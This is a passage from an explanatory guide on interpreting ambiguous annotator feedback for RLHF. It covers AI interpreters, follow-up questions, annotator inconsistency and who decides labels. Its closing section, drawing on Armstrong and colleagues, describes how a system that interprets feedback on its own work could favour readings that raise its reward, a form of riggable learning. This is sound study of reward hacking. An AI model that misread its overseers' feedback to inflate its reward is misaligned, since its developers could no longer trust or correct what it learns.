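The most serious risk is that the interpreter reports which output it would have chosen. Developers sometimes want an AI judge's own opinion. For example, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) includes a prompt for finding wrong labels in preference data, in which a language model judges for itself whether the chosen output is better. This may be a reasonable way to find suspicious labels, but a developer who interpreted comments this way would be replacing the annotator's judgment with the model's.

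Language models can follow their usual preferences even when instructed otherwise. Pitis and colleagues told several models to rate poor outputs higher because the goal was to find bad examples. On one dataset, the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model still agreed with the ordinary preferences 86.5% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did so 30.9% of the time, so it mostly followed the instruction. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. A developer can test an interpreter with comments that most models would disagree with, such as "I prefer B because it leaves out the sources".

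An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose that, among people who prefer A, the interpreter misreads 1% of comments as favouring B when it likes A itself, and 9% when it likes B. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 5%. In the conflict above, the probability that the person prefers B is 0.74 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Using the average gives 0.36, which is wrong in both cases. To check for this, the developer can ask the model for its own choice in a separate call, without the comment, and then calculate the error rate for each case.

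One safeguard is to require the interpreter to quote the words it relied on, so that software can check that they appear in the comment. This catches invented quotations but not selective ones. An interpreter could quote only the first four words of "B is more accurate, but I would never send it to a client" and report a preference for B.

Another option is to let the interpreter return "unclear". Suppose this reduces correct readings of B from 90% to 80% and wrong ones from 5% to 1%. When the interpreter reports B in a conflict, the probability that the person prefers B then rises from 0.36 to 0.71. The interpreter gives a reading for fewer comments, but its readings are much more useful. The developer should keep the unclear comments and not treat them as ties.

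The developer should also hide which model wrote each output, in case the interpreter favours a particular source. Often the interpreter doesn't need the outputs, since a comment like "B is easier to follow" makes sense without them. For a comment like "the one with the table is better", the interpreter has to identify which output has a table, but it doesn't need to judge the table's quality.

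## Asking the annotator and changing the form

An annotator who ticks A but praises B is the best person to explain the response. But a follow-up question takes time that could go into new labels, so the developer has to decide when an answer is worth that time.

### When to ask

A question is useful if it prevents wrong labels:

value of a question = (accuracy after asking − accuracy before asking) × cost of a wrong label

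Suppose the developer's best reading of a response is right 70% of the time, and asking the annotator raises that to 95%. Each question then prevents 0.25 wrong labels on average. If a wrong label does as much harm as four new labels do good, each question is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 new label.

It is plausible that correcting a mistaken tick has as much effect as adding four correct ones. In the earlier example, where the model already scored the better output 1 higher, a correct tick had a force of 0.27 and a mistaken one had a force of 0.73 in the opposite direction. Replacing the mistaken tick with a correct one therefore changes the force by 1.00, which equals 3.7 correct ticks. If the model scores the outputs equally, the same calculation gives 2 correct ticks, and asking the annotator is worth half a label.

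These figures are upper limits because they apply to a developer who would otherwise commit to the best reading. A developer who uses a soft label of 0.7 instead already avoids some of the harm.

Some questions are not useful because no answer would change the label. If a double mark could mean either "equally good" or "I like both the same", the label is 0.5 in both cases. A question also doesn't help if the best reading is 97% likely to be right and annotators answer follow-up questions correctly 95% of the time, because even if the annotator contradicts that reading, it is still 63% likely to be right.

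A question about a habit can be worth much more, because it can settle many responses at once. In an earlier example, there was an 89% chance that one annotator was reading the scale backwards. If the developer reverses 200 of that person's ticks on this evidence, there is an 11% chance that all 200 will be wrong. If one question raises the 89% to 95%, it prevents 12 wrong labels on average, which is worth up to 48 new labels.

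The main alternative is to send the item to a second annotator, who can say which output they prefer but not what the first annotator meant. If two annotators agree 73% of the time, a second opinion raises the accuracy of the reading only from 70% to 73%. This prevents 0.03 wrong labels, which is worth 0.12 of a new label. The second annotator's response is also a label. If a second label on the same pair is as useful as a label on a new one, the developer gets the value of 1.12 labels for the price of one, and the follow-up question is the better choice if it costs less than 0.88 of a label.

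If annotators agree less than 70% of the time, a second opinion can never overturn the 70% reading. Agreement can easily be that low. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), pairs of graduate students compared the same outputs, and the two students in each pair gave the same answer (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time.

Asking a second annotator is still better than going back to the first if the first has left the project or never had a preference to explain. An AI judge is easy to question, but a new call judges the outputs afresh and has no record of what an earlier call meant.

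### How to ask

The best time to ask is straight after the response, while the annotator still remembers the outputs. A week later they would have to read both again, which could take as much work as a new label. The question should include the original item and the annotator's response, but not how the system interpreted that response.

Here is a leading question for the person who ticked A and praised B:

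"Your comment suggests that you prefer B. Did you mean to tick B?" (Yes / No)

This reveals the system's guess and implies that the tick was a mistake. "No" is also ambiguous, because it could come from someone who prefers A or from someone with no preference. A better version is:

"You ticked A and wrote 'B is more accurate and easier to follow'. Which of these is closest to your view?"

- A is better overall
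- B is better overall
- I have no preference
- I can't judge these outputs
- I made a mistake and want to answer again
- Something else (please explain)

Suppose that 40% of annotators agree with whatever the question suggests, and the rest answer correctly 95% of the time. If the system's guess is right 70% of the time, a leading question gets correct answers 85% of the time, compared with 95% for a neutral question. It therefore prevents 0.15 wrong labels per question instead of 0.25. It also makes the system look more accurate than it is, because annotators confirm its guess 81% of the time.

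If the developer asks only about odd responses, annotators may learn that writing comments means extra work and stop writing them. Asking the same question about a few ordinary responses makes this less likely.

No experiment on follow-up questions supports this advice about timing and wording. The closest research is on robot teaching, and it covers when to request new feedback, not how to ask what earlier feedback meant.

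The 95% in the calculation is also an assumption, and it may be too high. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students judged the same outputs both by rating each one and by comparing them, and their two answers matched only 60% of the time. This suggests that a follow-up question should keep the original format, although it doesn't measure how well people explain a response they have just given. If answers to follow-up questions are right only 80% of the time, a question is worth at most 0.4 of a new label.

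### Choosing what to ask and in which format

A developer who can ask for feedback in several ways also has to choose between them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) proposes a method for a robot that can do its task but lacks information about which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. The robot can ask a person to approve an action, correct it, choose the safer of two actions or demonstrate a safe one, among other formats. In some formats, the person also says how severe the harm is.

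With a limited budget for questions, the robot repeats four steps:

1. Group similar situations, such as all the places where a vase stands on carpet.
2. Choose situations to ask about, with at least one from each group and more from groups where the last feedback contradicted the robot's predictions.
3. Choose a format, considering how informative it has been, how likely the person is to reply and how much effort a reply takes. Formats that the robot has rarely used get a bonus, so that it keeps trying them.
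4. Update the predictions with the new feedback.

In step 2, the robot compares the feedback with the predictions it made beforehand. Its updated predictions would show how well it had learned from the feedback, but not where it had been wrong.

A simple version of step 3 would score each type of request by multiplying the information in a reply by the chance of getting one, then dividing by the effort. Suppose a correction provides 6 units of information and takes 3 units of effort, and requests for corrections get a reply half the time. Their score is 1.0. An approval provides 2 units of information and takes 1 unit of effort, and requests for approvals get a reply 90% of the time, so their score is 1.8. The robot therefore starts by asking for approvals. Once each approval provides only 1 unit of information, the score for approvals falls to 0.9 and the robot switches to asking for corrections.

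In four simulated tasks, the robot caused about as little harm as it did with rival methods, or less. These included always asking in the format that took the least effort and always asking in the one most likely to get a reply. In the vase task, however, its caution raised its average route cost to 63.0, compared with 54.5 for a robot that knew the true penalties and 36.0 for one that ignored the vases. The best order of formats also varied between tasks, so a developer could hardly have fixed it in advance. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot was pushing a box, but after them when it was avoiding vases.

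Anand and Saisubramanian used simulated feedback and recorded game data, and they leave tests with users to future work. They assume that feedback is immediate and accurate, and that the effort each format takes and how often people reply are known in advance. The assumption of accuracy rules out off-protocol responses, and it can fail even in their own set-up. If both actions in a choice are harmful, the simulated person picks one at random and the robot records it as acceptable, which is the "both bad" problem again.

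A developer can choose the format of a follow-up question based on what information is missing. If the annotator answered "neither", asking them to rate each output would show how good or bad it is, which a second comparison could not. If the annotator's comment contradicts their tick, repeating the comparison is enough.

### Avoiding pairs that people can't tell apart

Developers can also save annotators' time by not showing them pairs that are too similar to judge. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for clips of simulated robots. Annotators can skip a pair without giving a reason, and the method uses those skips to predict which other pairs people would find too similar and shows fewer of them.

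The method represents each clip as a list of 16 numbers, which works like a position on a map. Training arranges the map by two rules. The first moves two clips apart if an annotator could rank them, and closer together if the annotator skipped the pair. On its own, this rule could put all the skipped clips at one point, and it ignores which clip won. The second rule therefore takes two ranked pairs, with winners W₁ and W₂ and losers L₁ and L₂, and makes this quantity as small as possible:

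d(W₁, W₂) + d(L₁, L₂) − d(W₁, L₂) − d(W₂, L₁)

where d is the distance between two clips. This brings the winners together and the losers together, and keeps winners away from losers. It also makes good use of a small dataset, since 100 ranked pairs can be combined in 4,950 ways.

The method then checks which distances on the map usually led to a clear answer. Suppose annotators could rank 40% of pairs at a short distance and 90% at a long one. If these were the only two distances, the method would be 28 times as likely to keep a long-distance pair as a short-distance one. Of the pairs it keeps, it shows annotators the ones on which several reward models disagree most.

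Mu and colleagues first tested this with a simulated annotator that skipped a pair if the clips' total rewards differed by less than half the reward of an average clip. The table shows the share of pairs that the annotator could rank. The last column is for OPRL, an earlier method that also picks the pairs on which reward models disagree most, but doesn't first remove the ambiguous ones.

| Task | CLARIFY | Standard reward model | OPRL |
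| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning a dial | 76% | 47% | 32% |
| Hammering a nail | 63% | 50% | 13% |
| Sweeping an object to a target | 69% | 37% | 26% |
| Walking | 47% | 36% | 16% |

Collecting more clear answers doesn't always produce a better robot. OPRL had the fewest clear answers on every task, yet its robot turned the dial 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the standard reward model. CLARIFY's robot succeeded 78% of the time. When Mu and colleagues changed CLARIFY to select only the pairs most likely to be clear, its success rate fell to 61%, probably because the pairs were too similar. A developer therefore has to balance how clear the pairs are against how varied they are.

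A test with human labellers also compared CLARIFY with OPRL on the walking task, using 100 pairs in each of three runs per method. The labellers gave a preference on 63% of CLARIFY's pairs and 53% of OPRL's, and those preferences agreed with the true reward 87% and 67% of the time, respectively. For every 100 pairs shown, CLARIFY therefore got about 55 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, against 36 and 18 for OPRL. The robot trained on CLARIFY's labels also scored higher (421 against 266). But this was one task, and the labellers were the researchers themselves, so ordinary annotators might do less well.

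CLARIFY assumes that people skip pairs because the clips are similar. The simulated annotator skipped only for that reason, but real annotators also skip pairs they don't understand. If someone who can't read Welsh skips two Welsh outputs, the method will move them together on the map even if one is excellent and the other is nonsense. Developers should find out why people skip pairs before using this method.

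Avoiding close pairs can also make the reward model overconfident about near-ties, as happened with Chen and colleagues' translation model. Showing annotators some close pairs, with a box to mark ties, would reduce that risk.

### Teaching people to answer as the learner expects

A tie box prevents some malformed responses from people, and a forced schema does the same for AI judges. But a valid answer can still mean something different from what the learner assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this mismatch by changing how people answer instead of changing the learner.

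Their participants compared short paths taken by a delivery van on a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. Suppose the van starts six moves from the destination. On path A, it makes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins. On path B, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects none.

| | Path A | Path B |
| --- | --- | --- |
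| Score so far | −1 | −3 |
| Most it can still earn | 41 | 47 |
| Best possible final score | 40 | 44 |

Most reward learning assumes that people compare the scores so far, called the partial return. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives path A a 0.88 probability of being chosen. People may instead compare how far each path falls short of the best possible play, called its regret. Path A has a regret of 4 and path B has none, so the formula gives path B a 0.98 probability of being chosen. If someone ticks B because it is the better way to play, their tick will count as evidence that coins are bad under the partial return assumption.

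Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to make people follow one rule or the other:

- They displayed the relevant score beside each path. This needs the true reward, which a real project doesn't have, so it only shows how far people can be influenced.
- They taught people to calculate the relevant score, with practice and corrections, and then asked which path scored higher. In a follow-up, people learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged paths in a different game, set in space.
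- They changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows how often people's answers matched the intended rule.

| Change | Intended rule | Control group | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
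| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Taught the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Taught the rule in another game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the score and teaching the rule both had large effects. Rewording the question raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points but did not change agreement with regret. Regret training did not carry over to the new game, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. People trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return.

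The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had nine or ten. The significance test for these figures treats hundreds of answers as independent, although each person gave up to 50 of them, so the evidence for the smaller effects is weaker than it looks.

New wording can also have an unintended effect. In another version of the game, tunnels moved the van to a random place. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the expected outcome of a path. It had no significant effect on whether they did so, but it moved their answers significantly towards regret.

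Better agreement with a rule did not always produce a better reward function. People who had learned partial return followed it more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to good behaviour less often than those learned from the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a limit on what partial return can reveal about the reward. With the reworded questions, the learned reward functions improved for both rules, even though people's answers had not moved towards regret.

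It may be easier to change the learner than to change how annotators answer. In the wording experiment, the control group's answers matched regret 69.9% of the time, while answers given after rewording matched partial return only 65.2% of the time. A developer might still prefer partial return because it is simpler to compute. The choice between the two makes little difference for single chatbot replies, but it could matter for an AI agent that works through many steps. An annotator might reward an agent for what it has achieved so far or for making sensible decisions, and the form should make clear which to judge.

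### Does the new form change the answer?

These changes may alter what people say they want, as well as how they express it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed not to change people's values, but their experiment could not test whether they succeeded, because they told every participant how many points each thing was worth, whereas real annotators bring their own values.

Their survey gives some reason for concern. People rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. The partial return group largely followed a rule that many of them only half accepted.

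This isn't necessarily harmful if the developer records the answers, like comments that name a standard, as judgements by that rule and not as overall preferences. The objection is harder to answer if people have no settled preference and make one up when they see the question, because the wording may then help create the preference.

Two studies compared ratings and rankings of the same outputs. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual outputs and, separately, choices between pairs, from both people and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They counted the output with the higher score as preferred, and equal scores as a tie. Dsouza and Kovatchev did much the same with scores from 1 to 5, and had the same students answer in both formats, at different times and with the items in a new order.

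| Annotators | Same answer in both formats | Tie in one, preference in the other | Opposite preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (Bansal and colleagues) | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (Bansal and colleagues) | 42% | 49% | 9% |
| Students (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 60% | 28% | 12% |

The first study's figure of about 60% disagreement between ratings and rankings exaggerates the problem. Most of the disagreements involve a tie, and on a coarse scale someone who slightly prefers A may still give both outputs a 5. Ratings and rankings favored opposite outputs in 9–14% of cases, which is better evidence that the answer changed.

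Some of those may also have other causes. In Bansal and colleagues' study, different people may have given the ratings and the rankings. The students did answer in both formats, but nobody asked them to answer twice in the same format, so it isn't clear how many of their answers would have changed even if the format hadn't.

Still, some evidence suggests that people judge different things in different formats. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, people who ranked the outputs preferred a dense one because the other was dull, while people who rated the same outputs marked the dense one down for being dense and not following the instructions.

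The format also affected which items caused disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' scores were at least three points apart. Only about a quarter of the items ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other. Changing the form may therefore resolve some unclear responses but create others, and a method like CLARIFY may have to relearn which pairs to avoid. Neither format was clearly more reliable, and combining the students' ratings and comparisons did not resolve the ambiguous items.

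These differences can carry over into a trained system. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 outputs from a language model. When people judged the results by ranking, the reward model trained on rankings improved the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on rankings and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who collects feedback and tests the system in the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

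Changes that help people say what they already think, such as a tie box or words printed beside the numbers, are less risky than training people to follow a rule. But any change can affect the answers. Before switching, the developer can have some annotators judge the same items on both forms, and others judge them twice on the old one. If answers match 80% of the time between the two rounds on the old form and 60% of the time across the two forms, the new form accounts for about 20 percentage points of the 40% mismatch, and the rest is ordinary inconsistency.

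## Testing whether a reading is right

An annotator who answers the same question differently on two days may not have had a settled opinion on either day. If so, there is no way to check whether a reading of the response is right, because there is no preference for it to match. A developer should therefore check whether the annotator had a preference before trying to work out what it was.

### Was there a preference to recover?

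Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four categories. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. Each set contains one person's scores for the same reply on different occasions.

| Category | Example | Test | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: the person has no opinion | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Repeat the item later | Leave it out or give it little weight |
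| Constructed preference: the person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Reword the question without changing its meaning | Improve the question and treat the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the form or the person's attention failed | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the form or screen annotators |
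| Genuine preference, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Check that answers are stable and fit the person's related views | Train on it, and keep real disagreements |

Each category needs a different remedy. More answers from the same people won't turn a non-attitude into an opinion, and removing annotators won't fix a confusing form.

Repeating or rewording a question won't reveal that an annotator consistently means something else by their answer. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive", or who always reads the scale backwards, will pass both tests. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators and comparing groups of them to find differences in interpretation.

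Non-attitudes can also be hard to tell from constructed preferences. The researchers decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, so they classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. They concede that a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores. A developer often doesn't need to decide between the two, since neither kind of response deserves full weight in training.

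### How inconsistent are annotators?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in a second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

In PluriHarms, 35.7% of pairs were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is less clear because the paper's main analysis gives 19.9% of 683 pairs, while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives 54.9% of 43,933 pairs.

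The researchers then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the AI model were identical. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, so these counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all responses.

PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts that, in the researchers' judgement, make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the paired ratings, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

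The claim that filtering flips 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm rests on a different measure of inconsistency, calculated for each annotator and each theme, such as privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random set of their ratings

The ratio is near 0 when a person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, and near 1 when their ratings vary as much within the theme as across the whole dataset. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five at a time, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful.

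The paper's appendix reports that 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) flipped when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and another 11 flipped when only the less consistent half voted. The total is 28 (18.7%), so the headline figure may combine the two. If it does, removing the less consistent half changed about one verdict in nine. Some of those verdicts may be so close that any change of voters would flip them. Comparing the result with that of a randomly chosen half would test this.

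The paper also states that filtering shifts average ratings by 13 points, but 13 points is the difference between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half that.

### Does filtering remove minority views?

The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, so filtering could have removed careless answers or the opinions of people who are harder to alarm.

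The inconsistency ratio can't settle this, because it can be high for a careful annotator. Suppose two themes each contain five prompts, ranging from harmless to dangerous. One annotator gives every prompt in the first theme a 90 and every prompt in the second a 40, which produces a ratio of 0. Another rates the prompts in each theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in line with how dangerous they are. The second annotator's ratio is about 1.1, so the filter would remove that annotator first. This could happen in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that span the whole range of harm.

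Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower harm ratings, although personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted the inconsistency ratio. So there is little sign that the filter removes any one demographic group, but it may still remove an opinion shared by people in several groups.

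Consistency on repeated items is a fairer basis for filtering annotators than agreement with other annotators. If an annotator rates a prompt 20 when everyone else rates it 80, and rates it close to 20 again a week later, the developer has good reason to keep the answer. An annotator whose two ratings are far apart is a better candidate for removal, even if their average is close to everyone else's. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering on inconsistency produces better reward models.

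### Why annotators disagree with each other

Developers often treat disagreement between annotators as a sign that one of them made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same outputs. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different outputs and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did.

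The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten types. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request had several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
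| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the AI claimed it could do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which kind of refusal was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the outputs | 14% | 24% |

In most of these disagreements, neither annotator is wrong. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one output described the server and the other imitated its command line. Annotators who disagreed about these outputs may have understood the request differently, in which case a clearer request would help more than another vote. If they disagree because one likes short answers and another likes long ones, both labels are correct and the developer should keep them.

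The last row covers faults in the outputs that some people missed, or noticed and considered less serious, so even that row is not a count of annotators' mistakes. No row covers an annotator who ticked the wrong box, so any such slips must be counted under the other causes. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text, and agreed with one another only moderately. Their study is good evidence that disagreement alone doesn't make a reading wrong, but weaker evidence about how often each cause occurs.

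### Known answers and repeated items

A developer can check the annotators first, then the form, then the readings, and finally the trained model, because a fault at one stage makes the results of later checks hard to interpret.

Items with known answers, often called golden questions, can expose careless annotators and reversed scales. They can also show how much an attentive person's ratings vary. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some very clear items and setting the limit for inconsistency at 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average change in ratings between repeats. If the average change is 6 points, with a standard deviation of 5, the limit falls between 13.5 and 16 points.

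Golden questions have to be easy because their answers must be known. An annotator can therefore pass all of them and still have no opinion on the difficult items, so the developer should repeat some ordinary items too. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others between an item and its repeat. On a project with 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000.

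The recommended minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person gives only a rough estimate of how consistently someone answers. If someone gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeated comparisons, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from about 58% to 92%. That is enough to distinguish them from someone who picks between two options at random, but not from a colleague whose rate is 70%.

A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how inconsistent ordinary annotators can be. Participants compared two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, where one reply had been written with access to personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6%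 when they had called it "slightly better", but this difference could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

The 95% interval for the 68.0% is about 57% to 78%, but it should be wider because each person contributed several comparisons. The remaining 32% includes "about the same" answers as well as reversals.

This kind of inconsistency limits how well any reading can match a response. Suppose there are only two answers, and each one reflects the person's lasting preference with probability q. Two answers then agree with probability

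q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. Even a developer who knew everyone's lasting preferences perfectly would correctly predict only 80% of their individual answers. A reading that disagrees with one response may therefore still be right about the person.

### Patterns in malformed responses

The next check is to count malformed responses by annotator, by item and by version of the form. Competing readings predict different patterns, so the counts can show which reading is wrong.

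| Explanation of double marks | Where they should be most common |
| --- | --- |
| The annotator sees a tie | On pairs that divide other annotators |
| The annotator forgot to erase a first tick | On pairs where others prefer the output ticked second |
| The annotator is careless | With a few people, whatever the pair |
| The form is faulty | On one version or device, for nearly everyone |

In the earlier calculation, most double marks came from people who saw a tie, and double marks were about three times as common on equal outputs as on pairs where A led by 3. If a developer finds that double marks are equally common on both kinds of pair, perceived ties probably don't explain most of them.

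When each annotator returns only a few dozen responses, differences between annotators can be due to chance. If 100 annotators each return 50 responses, and every response has a 2% chance of being malformed, about two annotators will return four or more malformed responses. Versions of the form are easier to compare because each has many more responses, but they must be compared on the same items. If phone users happened to get the closest pairs, they would probably mark both options more often even if the form had no faults.

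### Confirming a sample blind

To test the readings, the developer asks the annotators what they meant by a random sample of their responses, without showing them the system's readings. If the annotators are no longer available, other people can interpret the original responses, but this tests only whether the readings are natural.

Suppose annotators confirm 82 of 100 readings. The 95% interval for the true confirmation rate is then about 73% to 88%. If they confirmed 328 of 400, it would be about 78% to 85%. Checking four times as many readings makes the interval about half as wide.

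The average can be high even if the method works on only one kind of response. If the sample contained 70 double marks and 30 written comments, the 82 confirmations might be 66 double marks and 16 comments. The method would then read comments correctly only about half the time, with an interval of 36% to 70%. A developer who plans to use both kinds of response should sample enough of each.

The developer should also compare the result with a baseline. If coding every double mark as a tie would have been right 80% of the time, a complicated model that is right 82% of the time is only a small improvement. The developer should finalize both methods before looking at the answers and test them on the same sample.

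Annotators can misremember what they meant, so the share of readings they confirm only approximates the share that are right. If there are two possible readings and annotators report the correct one 95% of the time, a confirmation rate of 82% implies that about 86% of the readings were right. After a long delay, a low confirmation rate may reflect poor memory more than wrong readings.

### Retraining under each coding

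Some readings will remain uncertain even after confirmation. For these, the developer can train the model once under each defensible coding and see which conclusions change.

Suppose 1,000 people compare outputs from two models, X and Y. X gets 470 votes, Y gets 440, and 90 people mark both. In the click log, 25 of those 90 ticked X last and 65 ticked Y last.

| Coding of the double marks | Share for X |
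| --- | --- |
| Dropped | 51.6% |
| Half a vote each | 51.5% |
| A vote for the output ticked last | 49.5% |

X wins under two codings and Y wins under the third, so the developer shouldn't announce a winner. The bounds for discarded responses would span a wider range than these shares do, because they include the implausible case that all 90 people meant X.

Results vary between training runs even when the coding is the same, so the developer should train several times with each coding. If accuracy varies by one point between those runs, a half-point difference between codings means little. The developer should also choose the codings in advance, because it is tempting to reject a coding as indefensible after it gives an unwelcome result.

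The way feedback is coded can affect some conclusions and not others, as an experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. They trained one reward model on the majority's label for each MultiPref pair, and another on every annotator's label. The first model gave the output it scored higher an average probability of 0.76, against 0.65 for the second, so confidence depended heavily on the coding. But both models were about as confident on pairs that divided annotators (0.80 and 0.66) as on pairs with high agreement (0.79 and 0.67). The finding that reward models don't distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones therefore holds under either coding.

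### Whose intention counts?

People can agree on the correct reading of an annotator's feedback and still disagree about the label. Suppose annotators use a form to mark which output better follows the user's request. The user has just lost a parent and wants a list of everything to do after a death. Output A offers condolences and three urgent tasks, while output B lists all twenty tasks. The annotator ticks A and writes, "B follows the request better, but A is the one I'd want them to get."

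It is clear what the annotator meant, and also that they did not answer the designers' question. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that an annotator might have, and each settles the case differently:

- **Extension.** The annotator stands in for the designers and should answer as they would. The designers asked which output follows the request, so the label is B. They are free to overrule the tick.
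- **Evidence.** The annotator helps the designers find something out. If they want to know which output follows the request, the comment supports B. If they want to know which output most people would prefer, the tick is one observation in favour of A.
- **Authority.** The annotator belongs to a group that is entitled to decide how the system should behave. The tick counts as a vote for A, and the designers may not change it because they disagree.

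Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has any authority. A group might, if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Few annotation projects are likely to meet both conditions.

The choice of role also affects which checks make sense. Golden answers written by the designers measure agreement with the designers, which suits the extension role. If the aim is to learn what the public wants, removing annotators who disagree with the designers defeats the purpose. Coyne cites the 2022 InstructGPT project, in which OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Consistent with that aim, they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cutoff when selecting annotators.

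Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role separately for each kind of question. The designers can reasonably decide whether a chatbot sounds cheerful or neutral. Evidence should determine whether a medicine's dose is correct and whether a community would find a word offensive, though in the second case the evidence is about people's views. Coyne favours giving a representative group authority over politically controversial questions. A project that mixes these questions on one form without telling annotators which role they have will collect answers to several questions under one label.

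Whatever role the designers choose, they should record what the annotator meant before deciding what to do about it. In the example, they should record that the annotator wanted the user to get A, and separately that the designers used B as the training label. If they record only B and call it an interpretation, they can later claim that annotators preferred B. Coyne warns about this kind of misattribution, where a company appears to share responsibility with its annotators while keeping control of the result.

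### Why the learner should not choose the readings

When a system being trained interprets ambiguous feedback about its own work, its readings determine its reward. Suppose 100 annotators write "fine, I suppose", half meaning it as approval and half as a complaint. If approval is worth 1 and a complaint is worth 0, the system earns 50 by reading every comment accurately and 100 by reading them all as approval. Training strengthens behaviour that earns more reward, so it will favour the inaccurate readings even if nobody designed the system to cheat.

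*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which parent the child asks for advice. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1.

If the parents always agree, the child can only discover which career they recommend. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning uninfluenceable, because the reward function depends on facts outside the learner's control. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career, which makes the learning riggable.

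More precisely, learning is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the learner does. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Asking either one then leads to the same expectation:

½ × R(banker) + ½ × R(doctor)

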